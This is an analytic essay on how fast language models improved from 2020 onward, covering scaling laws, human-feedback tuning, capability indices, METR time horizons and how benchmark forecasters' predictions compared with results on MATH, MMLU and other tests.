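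Ho and colleagues calculated that following DeepMind's formula instead of Kaplan's cuts the compute needed for a given prediction error by a factor of two to four. If the compute used doubles every six months, that reduction equals six months to a year of growth. Developers can make this gain only once, because it came from correcting a mistake.

The mistake had wasted a lot of computing power. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 model, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, so by the usual rule its training took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 50% more than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored higher on three of the four common-sense tests for which DeepMind gives scores for both models, mostly by small margins, and it needed far less computing power to run.

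### What human feedback added

InstructGPT had the same design as GPT-3 and most of the same training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 at three sizes using sample answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the computing a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the tuning added less than 2% to the computing used. The contractors' pay was a separate expense.

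The contractors preferred answers from the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions, so careful prompting could close a good part of the gap.

The paper's examples show where the tuned model's advantage came from. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while the tuned model wrote the story. When asked what a list in a piece of code is for, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options and stopped. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the point, and they mention that GPT-3 answered the code question roughly half the time. It had some of the ability, but it was about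 as likely to continue the text in a way the user did not want.

So the small model's win does not mean that it knew more than a model over a hundred times its size. On TruthfulQA it scored slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. The first version of the tuning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original training back in reversed most of the drop, but not all.

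The result is also specific to the people and prompts involved. The prompts mostly came from people trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, who naturally wrote instructions. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, though a separate group who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

The gain is still important. About 57% of the requests in OpenAI's sample were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while classification and question answering, the staples of public benchmarks, made up about 18%. When Ouyang and colleagues instead tuned GPT-3 on public collections of benchmark-style tasks, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the result almost four times out of five. For users, tuning in 2022 probably improved the models more than spending the same money on size could have, and that improvement hardly shows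 up in benchmark averages.

### How fast methods improved in general

Chinchilla and InstructGPT are only two cases, so researchers estimate the overall rate of improvement by measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI, collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The models were tested on predicting text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Ho and colleagues used the same kind of scaling law as DeepMind, but added a term for the date, so that a parameter or a token counts for more in a later model.

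"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the 30 months from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, the central estimate implies a 12-fold saving, and the interval implies a saving of about 4-fold to 100-fold. Combining the central estimate with the eightfold rise in compute up to PaLM gives the best model of late 2022 the equivalent of nearly a hundred times GPT-3's compute, with better methods and more computing power contributing roughly equally.

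The range is wide partly because developers introduced new methods and bigger computers at the same time, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. The estimate also counts better training text as a better method. It leaves out chain-of-thought prompting, majority votes and tuning on human feedback, since none of these is part of a model's original training. These techniques produced some of the largest gains of 2022, so the total saving in computing power on a mathematics test would be larger.

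Ho and colleagues also estimated each possible cause's share of the fall in prediction error between pairs of models. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the causes one by one in every order and averages the effect of each. These shares changed over time.

| From | To | More parameters and text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical network of 2012 | Typical network of 2016 | 59% | 41% |
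| Early transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Early transformer (2018) | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

A transformer is the kind of network that all the GPT models use. By this account, the lower error of the models at the start of the period came almost entirely from scale. Methods were still improving, but spending had grown faster. Across all the pairs of models they compared, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scale.

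*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges the idea of steady improvement behind such estimates. Its experiments suggest that reductions in the compute needed came in a few jumps and depend on model size. At 2023 compute levels, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from the Chinchilla result, which changed how developers balanced model size against the amount of training text. For tiny models, all the improvements tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about eight.

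If that is right, multiplying an average yearly rate by two and a half years is misleading for 2020 to 2022. The largest advance in methods came in 2017, before the period began, and the next largest came in the middle of it. Much of the transformer's benefit would also have appeared only later, when developers could afford models big enough to exploit it.

### Putting different tests on one scale

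MMLU did not exist before 2020 and stopped separating the best models a few years later, so it can't compare 2021 with 2016 or 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to get round this by combining many tests into a capability index, which gives each model a single number. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

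C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The logit of the score is α(C − D).

The scale can compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a middle one scores 73%. If α is 1, the middle model is one unit ahead. On a hard test, the middle model scores 27% and a new model scores 50%, so the new model is another unit ahead, or two units above the old one. Ho, Denain and colleagues made all such comparisons at once by finding the numbers that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

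To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its α to 1. A model with a capability of 1.01 should score 73% on WinoGrande, and one with 1.62 should score 83%. On a benchmark with a larger α, the same increase in capability would change the score more.

The main weakness is that a single number hides differences between abilities. Claude models, for example, do better on a programming benchmark than their overall score predicts, and worse on one that involves recognising places from pictures. The choice of tests also affects the result, and this collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. It has no test for image generators, so it can't be used to judge DALL-E 2 or Imagen.

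Other problems probably matter more for early models. The formula lets scores fall to 0%, but guessing alone would score higher than that on multiple-choice tests, and several models from 2020 barely beat guessing on the harder ones. Linking old and new models also requires plenty of models in between that were scored on both kinds of test, and the data include only a handful of models from 2019 to 2022.

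For that reason, the main analysis uses only models from 2023 onwards. The best score rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). In an appendix, Ho, Denain and colleagues add about 100 earlier scores, and the average rise falls to 0.42 units a year (0.37 to 0.46). It could have fallen because progress was slower in the earlier years, or because the formula places weak models badly.

Both versions show a possible acceleration in 2024. With the early data, progress sped up about 1.7-fold in the middle of that year. Without them, it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April. The method for detecting acceleration is not very reliable. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. But the estimate has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI still updates a rescaled version of the index. *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) and related pages give scores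 of 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Scores therefore rose about 10 points a year from March 2023 to August 2025 and have risen about 16 a year since.

### When was GPT-3?

The appendix gives capability scores of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is therefore about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that many people felt the later step was smaller. They suggest that models released in between, such as GPT-4o and o3, made GPT-5 less surprising, or that the early scores are wrong.

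We need a date for each model to calculate a yearly rate, but GPT-3 is hard to date. The version in the data, text-davinci-001, belongs to the InstructGPT family, which OpenAI announced in January 2022. It is not the GPT-3 model from May 2020.

| Step | Rise in capability | Time | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, counted from May 2020 | 0.61 | 2.8 years | 0.22 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, counted from January 2022 | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.54 |
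| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 0.99 | 2.4 years | 0.41 |

Progress up to GPT-4 was about half as fast as afterwards if measured from May 2020, or about a third faster if measured from January 2022. Neither date is quite right. January 2022 matches the model tested, but most of that model's ability came from training in 2020, and starting there leaves out more than half the period. May 2020 covers the whole period but gives the original GPT-3 the score of its successor.

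How much this matters depends on how the original GPT-3 would have scored. Progress from May 2020 would match the later rate of 0.41 units a year only if the original scored about 0.47, roughly half a unit below the tuned version. That seems like a large gap, because the index uses standard benchmarks, and Ouyang and colleagues found that tuning on human feedback did little for scores on such benchmarks and lowered some of them. OpenAI may have improved the model in other ways before 2022, so the original could still be somewhat weaker. If it scored 0.8, for example, the rate from May 2020 would be 0.29 units a year.

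On balance, the index points to slower progress from 2020 to early 2023 than in the following years. This evidence is weak because it depends on one early score that Ho, Denain and colleagues themselves call unreliable. The comparison also doesn't match the period exactly, because GPT-4 came out after ChatGPT.

The index also gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from compute. Among Meta's LLaMA models, which come in several sizes trained the same way, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by about 0.39 units. If GPT-4 really took 65 times GPT-3's compute, that increase alone would predict a rise of 0.70 units. The measured rise was slightly smaller, at 0.61 units, so by this estimate the extra compute could account for all of it.

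This is hard to reconcile with the 24-point rise on MMLU for 1.8 times the compute. The index covers many tests rather than one, but it relies on an undisclosed amount of compute and a doubtful starting score, while the MMLU comparison uses published figures for both. The MMLU result is better evidence that methods helped a great deal on that kind of question, and the index is a reason not to assume they helped as much everywhere.

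Ho, Denain and colleagues also used the index to estimate how quickly methods improve. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, but their estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold drop. Nearly all of their data come from after 2022, so these estimates are weak evidence about the earlier years.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

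METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise METR's original finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. They caution that the tasks are mainly in software and research engineering, and that the horizon for 80% success is roughly a quarter as long as the one for 50%.

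In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR revised its time horizons to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which works out to a doubling about every five months. METR's own estimates of the doubling time are 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method again, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. That would lengthen the five-month doubling time only slightly.

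If the horizon has grown more slowly on average since 2019 than since 2023, it must have grown more slowly before 2023 than after. This supports what the capability index suggests from different tests. But the two measures are not fully independent, because both concentrate on technical work and include few early models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues found that a simple formula converts their capability score into METR's horizon fairly well:

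horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This conversion gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, close to METR's value, and about 26 seconds for text-davinci-001. The 26-second figure is not a measurement, and any growth rate calculated from it has the same dating problem, but it roughly indicates the level these models had reached. A system that could handle half of the programming and research tasks that take a person 26 seconds might impress someone in conversation but still be little use for an afternoon's work.

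### Comparing the period with 2012 to 2019

Progress was also rapid in the years before GPT-3, much of it in recognising images. Hernandez and Brown (2020), cited by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, found that researchers could match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute. Spread over seven or eight years, that means the compute needed halved every 15 to 18 months. A later study of image classifiers, using a different method, estimated a halving every nine months, about the same as the estimate for language models.

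Language models also improved sharply in 2017 with the transformer. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it improved performance as much as using about seven times the compute would have, with a 95% interval from 3 to 46. They also tested whether methods began to improve faster at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. They found a large difference only for 2017. For the other years, including 2020, progress was usually only slightly faster afterwards, but the data were too noisy to rule out a modest change.

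So spending on compute did not grow exceptionally fast from 2020 to 2022, and there is no good evidence that methods improved exceptionally fast either. Progress has probably been faster since 2024, judging by the capability index and METR's time horizons.

Steady progress can look sudden on any one test. On a benchmark with an α of 3, a model's score rises from 20% to 80% when its capability increases by about 0.92 units. At the long-run average of 0.42 units a year, that takes just over two years. The score hardly moves for years beforehand and flattens out near the top afterwards, so anyone watching the test during those two years would see a dramatic change.

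Between 2020 and 2022, models improved on many kinds of task at nearly the same time. Scores on exam questions and competition mathematics rose steeply, and tuning made models follow ordinary requests from people who knew nothing about prompting. AlexNet and its successors had improved as quickly in some respects, but each could do only the task its developers had trained it for. The period from 2020 to 2022 was unusual because so many abilities became good enough to notice and so many people could try them.

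## Comparing the gains with what forecasters expected

In 2021 a group of paid forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would be about 13% the following summer, but it was 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, by a smaller margin, and came close on two computer vision tests. Language models therefore beat some informed expectations on record. But several forecasters did much better from mid-2022 onwards, even though progress stayed fast, so the early misses probably had a lot to do with how people were forecasting.

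### How to read a forecast

Anyone can check a forecast written down beforehand, unlike someone's memory of being amazed. If the forecast gives probabilities, it also shows how confident the forecaster was.

A forecaster predicts a benchmark score by dividing 100% probability among the possible scores. Their median is the score they think the result is equally likely to be above or below. If their 95th percentile is 20%, they think there is a one in twenty chance of a score above 20%. A 90% interval normally runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

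One result at a forecaster's 98th percentile doesn't prove much, since even a perfect forecaster will occasionally get one. If the probabilities are sound, results over many questions should spread evenly across the percentiles, with about one in ten outside the 90% interval. If most results land in the upper half, the forecaster tends to guess too low.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the probability given to the event and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. The rule rewards honesty. A person who really believes the chance is q, but reports p, expects a score of

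q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. The log score, ln(p) for the probability given to what actually happened, also rewards honesty but is much harsher on confident mistakes. If something happens that a forecaster thought had a 1% chance, the log score is −4.6, twice as bad as the −2.3 for a 10% chance, while the Brier score only rises from 0.81 to 0.98.

### Steinhardt's contest

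Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley whose research group had helped create MATH and MMLU, commissioned the 2021 forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The contest ran from August to the end of September. Participants forecast the highest score any model would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a model can recognise actions in short videos. The fourth measures robustness, which is how often a model still labels a picture correctly after someone has made tiny changes to fool it. It uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

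| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points | Within the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. On MMLU they expected a gain of about 7 points, and the models gained about 18. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, a talk at a workshop on AI and mathematics, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted".

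In 2023, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, noted that the forecasters in the contest had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They had some reason for caution, because the paper that introduced MATH had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. In 2021 he publicly called their median forecast for MATH in June 2025, 52%, surprisingly high. By 2025 models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset of the benchmark. He thinks the typical machine learning researcher would have forecast less accurately than he did. Nobody collected researchers' forecasts at the time, so this rests on his impression that he was more optimistic than his colleagues, and on at least one person telling his group that MATH was pointless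 because it was so far beyond any model.

### Possible excuses for the miss

Hypermind's entry form limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made some participants look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, complained about this limit when he published his forecasts, which predicted lower scores than the crowd's on both MATH and MMLU. After the results came in, he said he had not used the full width available for MATH, and he was 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile on a more flexible form. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that the limit had kept the result outside his 90% interval. So the limit may explain some of the miss on MMLU, but probably very little of the one on MATH.

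Forecasters also commonly give too little probability to extreme outcomes. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Lifland reviewed his numerical forecasts on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, and found that too many results fell in ranges he had considered very unlikely. His yes-or-no forecasts did not have this problem. Some of the shock over MATH may therefore come from a general difficulty with drawing probability curves, which would have produced surprises in other fields too.

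Steinhardt also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Their tool let them make the forecast range as wide as they liked, and they still gave about a three in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be below 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022. This result also answers the complaint that Hypermind's prizes, which averaged about $20 per participant per question, were too small to attract serious work. But Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's may not be fully independent.

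The timing of Minerva matters more than the width limit. Google published its result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If the paper had appeared a day later, the official record would have stayed at about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for June 2023, only 21%, would still have been too low. When progress comes in jumps, a forecast for a single date can miss by a lot in either direction. A better forecast for June 2022 might have given a large probability to almost no change and a smaller one to a big leap, with less in between.

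Forecasters also had very little evidence to go on. In mid-2021, the published MATH scores came from GPT-2 after extra training and from GPT-3 with few-shot prompting, both without chain-of-thought prompting or majority votes. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind TruthfulQA, argued afterwards that the forecasts should have been much wider because there had been so few attempts at MATH. He cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. He thought even a score of 80% on MATH deserved more than a 5% chance, though he admitted this was hindsight.

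Lifland largely agreed. He wrote that he had paid too little attention to how quickly models usually improve on new language benchmarks, citing SuperGLUE, where they beat the human score in about a year and a half. He also thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew them to the field. If he and Evans are right, a score of 50% was less remarkable than its place in the forecasters' distribution implies.

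The sample is a problem too. Steinhardt chose four benchmarks that interested him, and MATH and MMLU both depend on language models. If the four questions had been independent and the forecasters well calibrated, the chance of at least two results landing outside the 90% intervals would have been

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5%

The true figure is higher, because an unexpectedly good language model would probably do well on both tests. The contest is good evidence of a single surprise about language models, but much weaker evidence about AI in general.

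Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a more mixed picture in a larger set of 69 questions, from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. For each question, he found the percentile of the Metaculus forecast at which the result fell. Across all the questions, the percentiles were spread about as evenly as they would be for well-calibrated forecasts, with no sign of bias towards slow or fast progress. But the forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for measures of computing power and the number of research papers.

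Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. One question was about the world's most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months depends partly on conference deadlines. But his results make it unlikely that forecasters underestimated everything to do with AI. Researchers surveyed in 2016 also erred in both directions. Planned Obsolescence reports that AI reached milestones in language and programming sooner than they expected, and those in games and robotics later.

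### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for June 2023, after an hour of discussion with his research group. They estimated the MATH score in several ways, first by listing easy improvements to Minerva, such as a better method than a majority vote for choosing among its answers. They thought these would add about 21 points if a large company made a serious attempt, for a score of 71%.

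They then calculated that the record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, a pace that would take it to 85% in another year. Scores on other benchmarks had usually risen more slowly after a big first jump, so they assumed 60% of the earlier pace and again arrived at 71%. They also counted how often companies published major language models, and allowed a 12% chance that nobody would report significant progress on MATH. Steinhardt moved his forecast slightly towards Metaculus's, to a median of 73% with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%.

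For MMLU, the group noticed that the two best models were good at different things. With a majority vote, Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Since these make up a third of the 57 subjects, a model as good as Minerva on them and as good as Chinchilla on the rest would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score about 74%. The group thought that further improvements would bring it to about 79%, while the past trend, slowed by a quarter, suggested 85% or so when added to the same starting point. Steinhardt's final median was 82%.

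The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) also checked whether his reasoning had been right. OpenAI set the new MATH record after training GPT-4 further on mathematical text and on its own worked solutions. He had expected gains from larger models and better chains of thought, but had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more text. The improvement he had ranked first, a better way to choose among answers, added about 10 points, but these didn't count because OpenAI had used training data that the rules excluded. Even with those points, the result would have been below his 80th percentile of 84%.

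Two forecasts are too few to show that someone is well calibrated, but Metaculus users had made almost the same predictions. In July, Hypermind's forecasters predicted lower scores on both benchmarks. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, less than a combination of two existing models would already have scored. When their forecasts closed in August, the actual MMLU score of 86.4% was still far outside their distribution. They had badly underestimated MMLU for the second year in a row, although the MATH result fell within their range.

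### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, held a larger tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting on many kinds of questions). They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates the forecasts on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

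The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The last row concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
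|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the progress, but the experts were clearly closer. Their average log score across the four outcomes was −1.55, compared with −2.60 for the superforecasters. Four questions about closely related abilities are still a small sample. Events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time, so the experts' figures for MMLU and QuALITY would be unremarkable on their own, but the Olympiad result is harder to explain as bad luck.

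Minerva's release during the tournament may explain part of the gap between the groups on MATH. The superforecasters' first forecasts for 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%, barely above what Minerva scored in June 2022. Some superforecasters may not have known about Minerva yet, while the experts were more likely to have heard of it. Both groups had time to take it into account before their final forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%.

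The tournament's participants were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate.

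Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Such rules suit questions about rare events or slow-moving quantities, as many of these were, but the no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH.

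### A fast world or a poor model

Results above the forecasters' median can mean that progress sped up, or that the forecasters had underestimated how fast it already was. We can't tell which from the size of the miss, so we need to compare the forecast with something else.

Metaculus and Hypermind users both forecast the MMLU score for June 2023 at about the same time. Only the Hypermind forecast missed badly, even though its users had an extra month of information. Both groups were predicting the same progress, so the difference in accuracy must come from the forecasters or from how the platforms collected their answers. The 2021 forecasts for MATH don't allow a similar comparison, because nobody is known to have published a forecast close to 50% for June 2022.

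A simple rule based on the evidence available at the time might have done better than the forecasters. MATH had no useful trend to extend in 2021, but they could have used the history of other language benchmarks. If large jumps in the first year or two were common, the forecasters should have allowed for one. LAMBADA and SuperGLUE suggest that they were, but two examples chosen after the fact can't establish how common. Lifland had not seen a thorough analysis of this when he wrote his retrospective. A list of every major language benchmark from before 2021, with its best score one year after release, would largely settle the question.

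Forecasting each step separately would reveal even more, because a prediction about MATH scores depends on how much developers will spend, how much computing power the money will buy, and how much that power and new methods will raise the score. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and predicted that the figure would pass $1 billion by 2025. Someone who underestimates spending will also tend to underestimate scores, even if they know what each dollar will buy.

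For MATH in 2021, the forecasters seem to have underestimated how much a few cheap methods could add to a large model. Much of Minerva's gain came from specialised training text, chains of thought and majority votes. An unexpected burst of spending is not a good explanation, because training compute grew slightly more slowly than usual between GPT-3 and PaLM. The forecasters' error therefore seems to have come mainly from a poor model of progress, although methods for mathematics did improve quickly that year, and few people could have predicted which ones would work.

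If inexperience caused the forecasters' surprises, those surprises should also become smaller with practice, even while the technology keeps changing rapidly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. The starting scores in the table are from before OpenAI announced its o3 model. With o3, the record was already 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

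| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

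These are very large gains for one year, but most were in line with the median forecast. The forecast was far too low only for Cybench, and it was somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified. Progress can be fast without being surprising, so surprise is not a good measure of speed.

The respondents, though, were better prepared than most people for a year of rapid progress. Most had come through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

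Broader groups of experts continue to be surprised. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

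A reader pointed out in a comment that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each and three in total. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the highest score on record. But five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%, so this result can't show that the models were four or five years ahead of the experts' expectations.

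METR's time horizon provides a better-grounded case. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

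People who follow the field closely have also underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the 50% horizon already looked clearly too low by early March. Faster progress explains at least part of that error, because the horizon has been doubling more quickly since 2024 than it did before, according to METR's figures. There is no comparable evidence of acceleration to explain the errors in the 2021 MATH forecasts.

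## Extrapolating from three years of results

At the end of 2022, forecasters had about four usable record scores on MMLU and only two on MATH. Two reasonable curves through the same points can reach 90% nine or ten months apart, and whether majority votes are counted changes the projected date for MATH by up to a year and a half. A few years of scores are therefore a poor guide to the future on their own. An extrapolation is more reliable when the trend has a known reason. The best-known reason is the regular relation between computing power and prediction error, but even that doesn't show which skills a model will have.

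### When would models reach 90%?

The MMLU scores are GPT-3's 43.9% (September 2020), Gopher's 60.0% (December 2021), Chinchilla's 67.6% (March 2022) and Flan-PaLM's 75.2% (October 2022). If t is the number of months since September 2020, the straight line that fits them best is

score = 43.4% + 1.26% × t

which reaches 90% after 37 months. On the logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the best line is

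ln(p/(1 − p)) = −0.28 + 0.054 × t

This line reaches 90%, or 2.20 logits, after 46 months. On MATH, the record rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or to 33.6% without a majority vote. Because a straight line fits any two points perfectly, two scores are not enough to test whether the trend is linear.

| Scores used | Straight line reaches 90% | Logit line reaches 90% | Models reached 90% |
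|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, from GPT-3 | October 2023 | July 2024 | December 2023 |
| MMLU, from UnifiedQA (48.9%) | January 2024 | December 2024 | December 2023 |
| MATH, with a vote | August 2023 | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| MATH, one answer | February 2025 | April 2024 | September 2024 |

Google reported 90.0% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra, using 32 chains of thought per question. It reported 91.1% on MATH for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics, which generated 256 answers to each problem for another model to choose from. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on a 500-problem subset of MATH with a single answer per problem.

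The straight line for MMLU was off by only two months, but this was partly luck. It gave 81% for March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the last few points then took nine months. The line passes 100% in the middle of 2024. On MATH, both lines through the scores with a vote were too high, at 85% and 89% for June 2023. By then, OpenAI had reached 69.6% on the same 500-problem subset with a majority vote, and 78.2% when a second model chose among the answers.

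The logit line gives a later date than the straight line on MMLU but an earlier one on MATH, because scores on the two tests started at different levels. The MATH record rose by 2.61 logits between 2021 and 2022 and needed another 2.19 to reach 90%. In percentage points, the remaining gain was nearly as large as the gain already made. The two scores are not enough to determine which scale is right.

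Four scores are enough to estimate the error. If MMLU scores followed a straight line with random scatter, the 95% interval for the slope would run from about 0.8 to 1.7 points a month. At those rates, scores would reach 90% between April 2023 and November 2024. The interval is this wide even though the line passes within 2.5 points of every score, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the true trend isn't linear.

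An extrapolation by model size was much less accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated in 2021 that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH. Their scores for GPT-2 imply a similar number. Accuracy rose from 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% with 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, another 33 points would take 26 tenfold increases. Fifteen months after the estimate, Minerva passed 40% with 540 billion parameters, fewer than predicted by a factor of more than 10²³.

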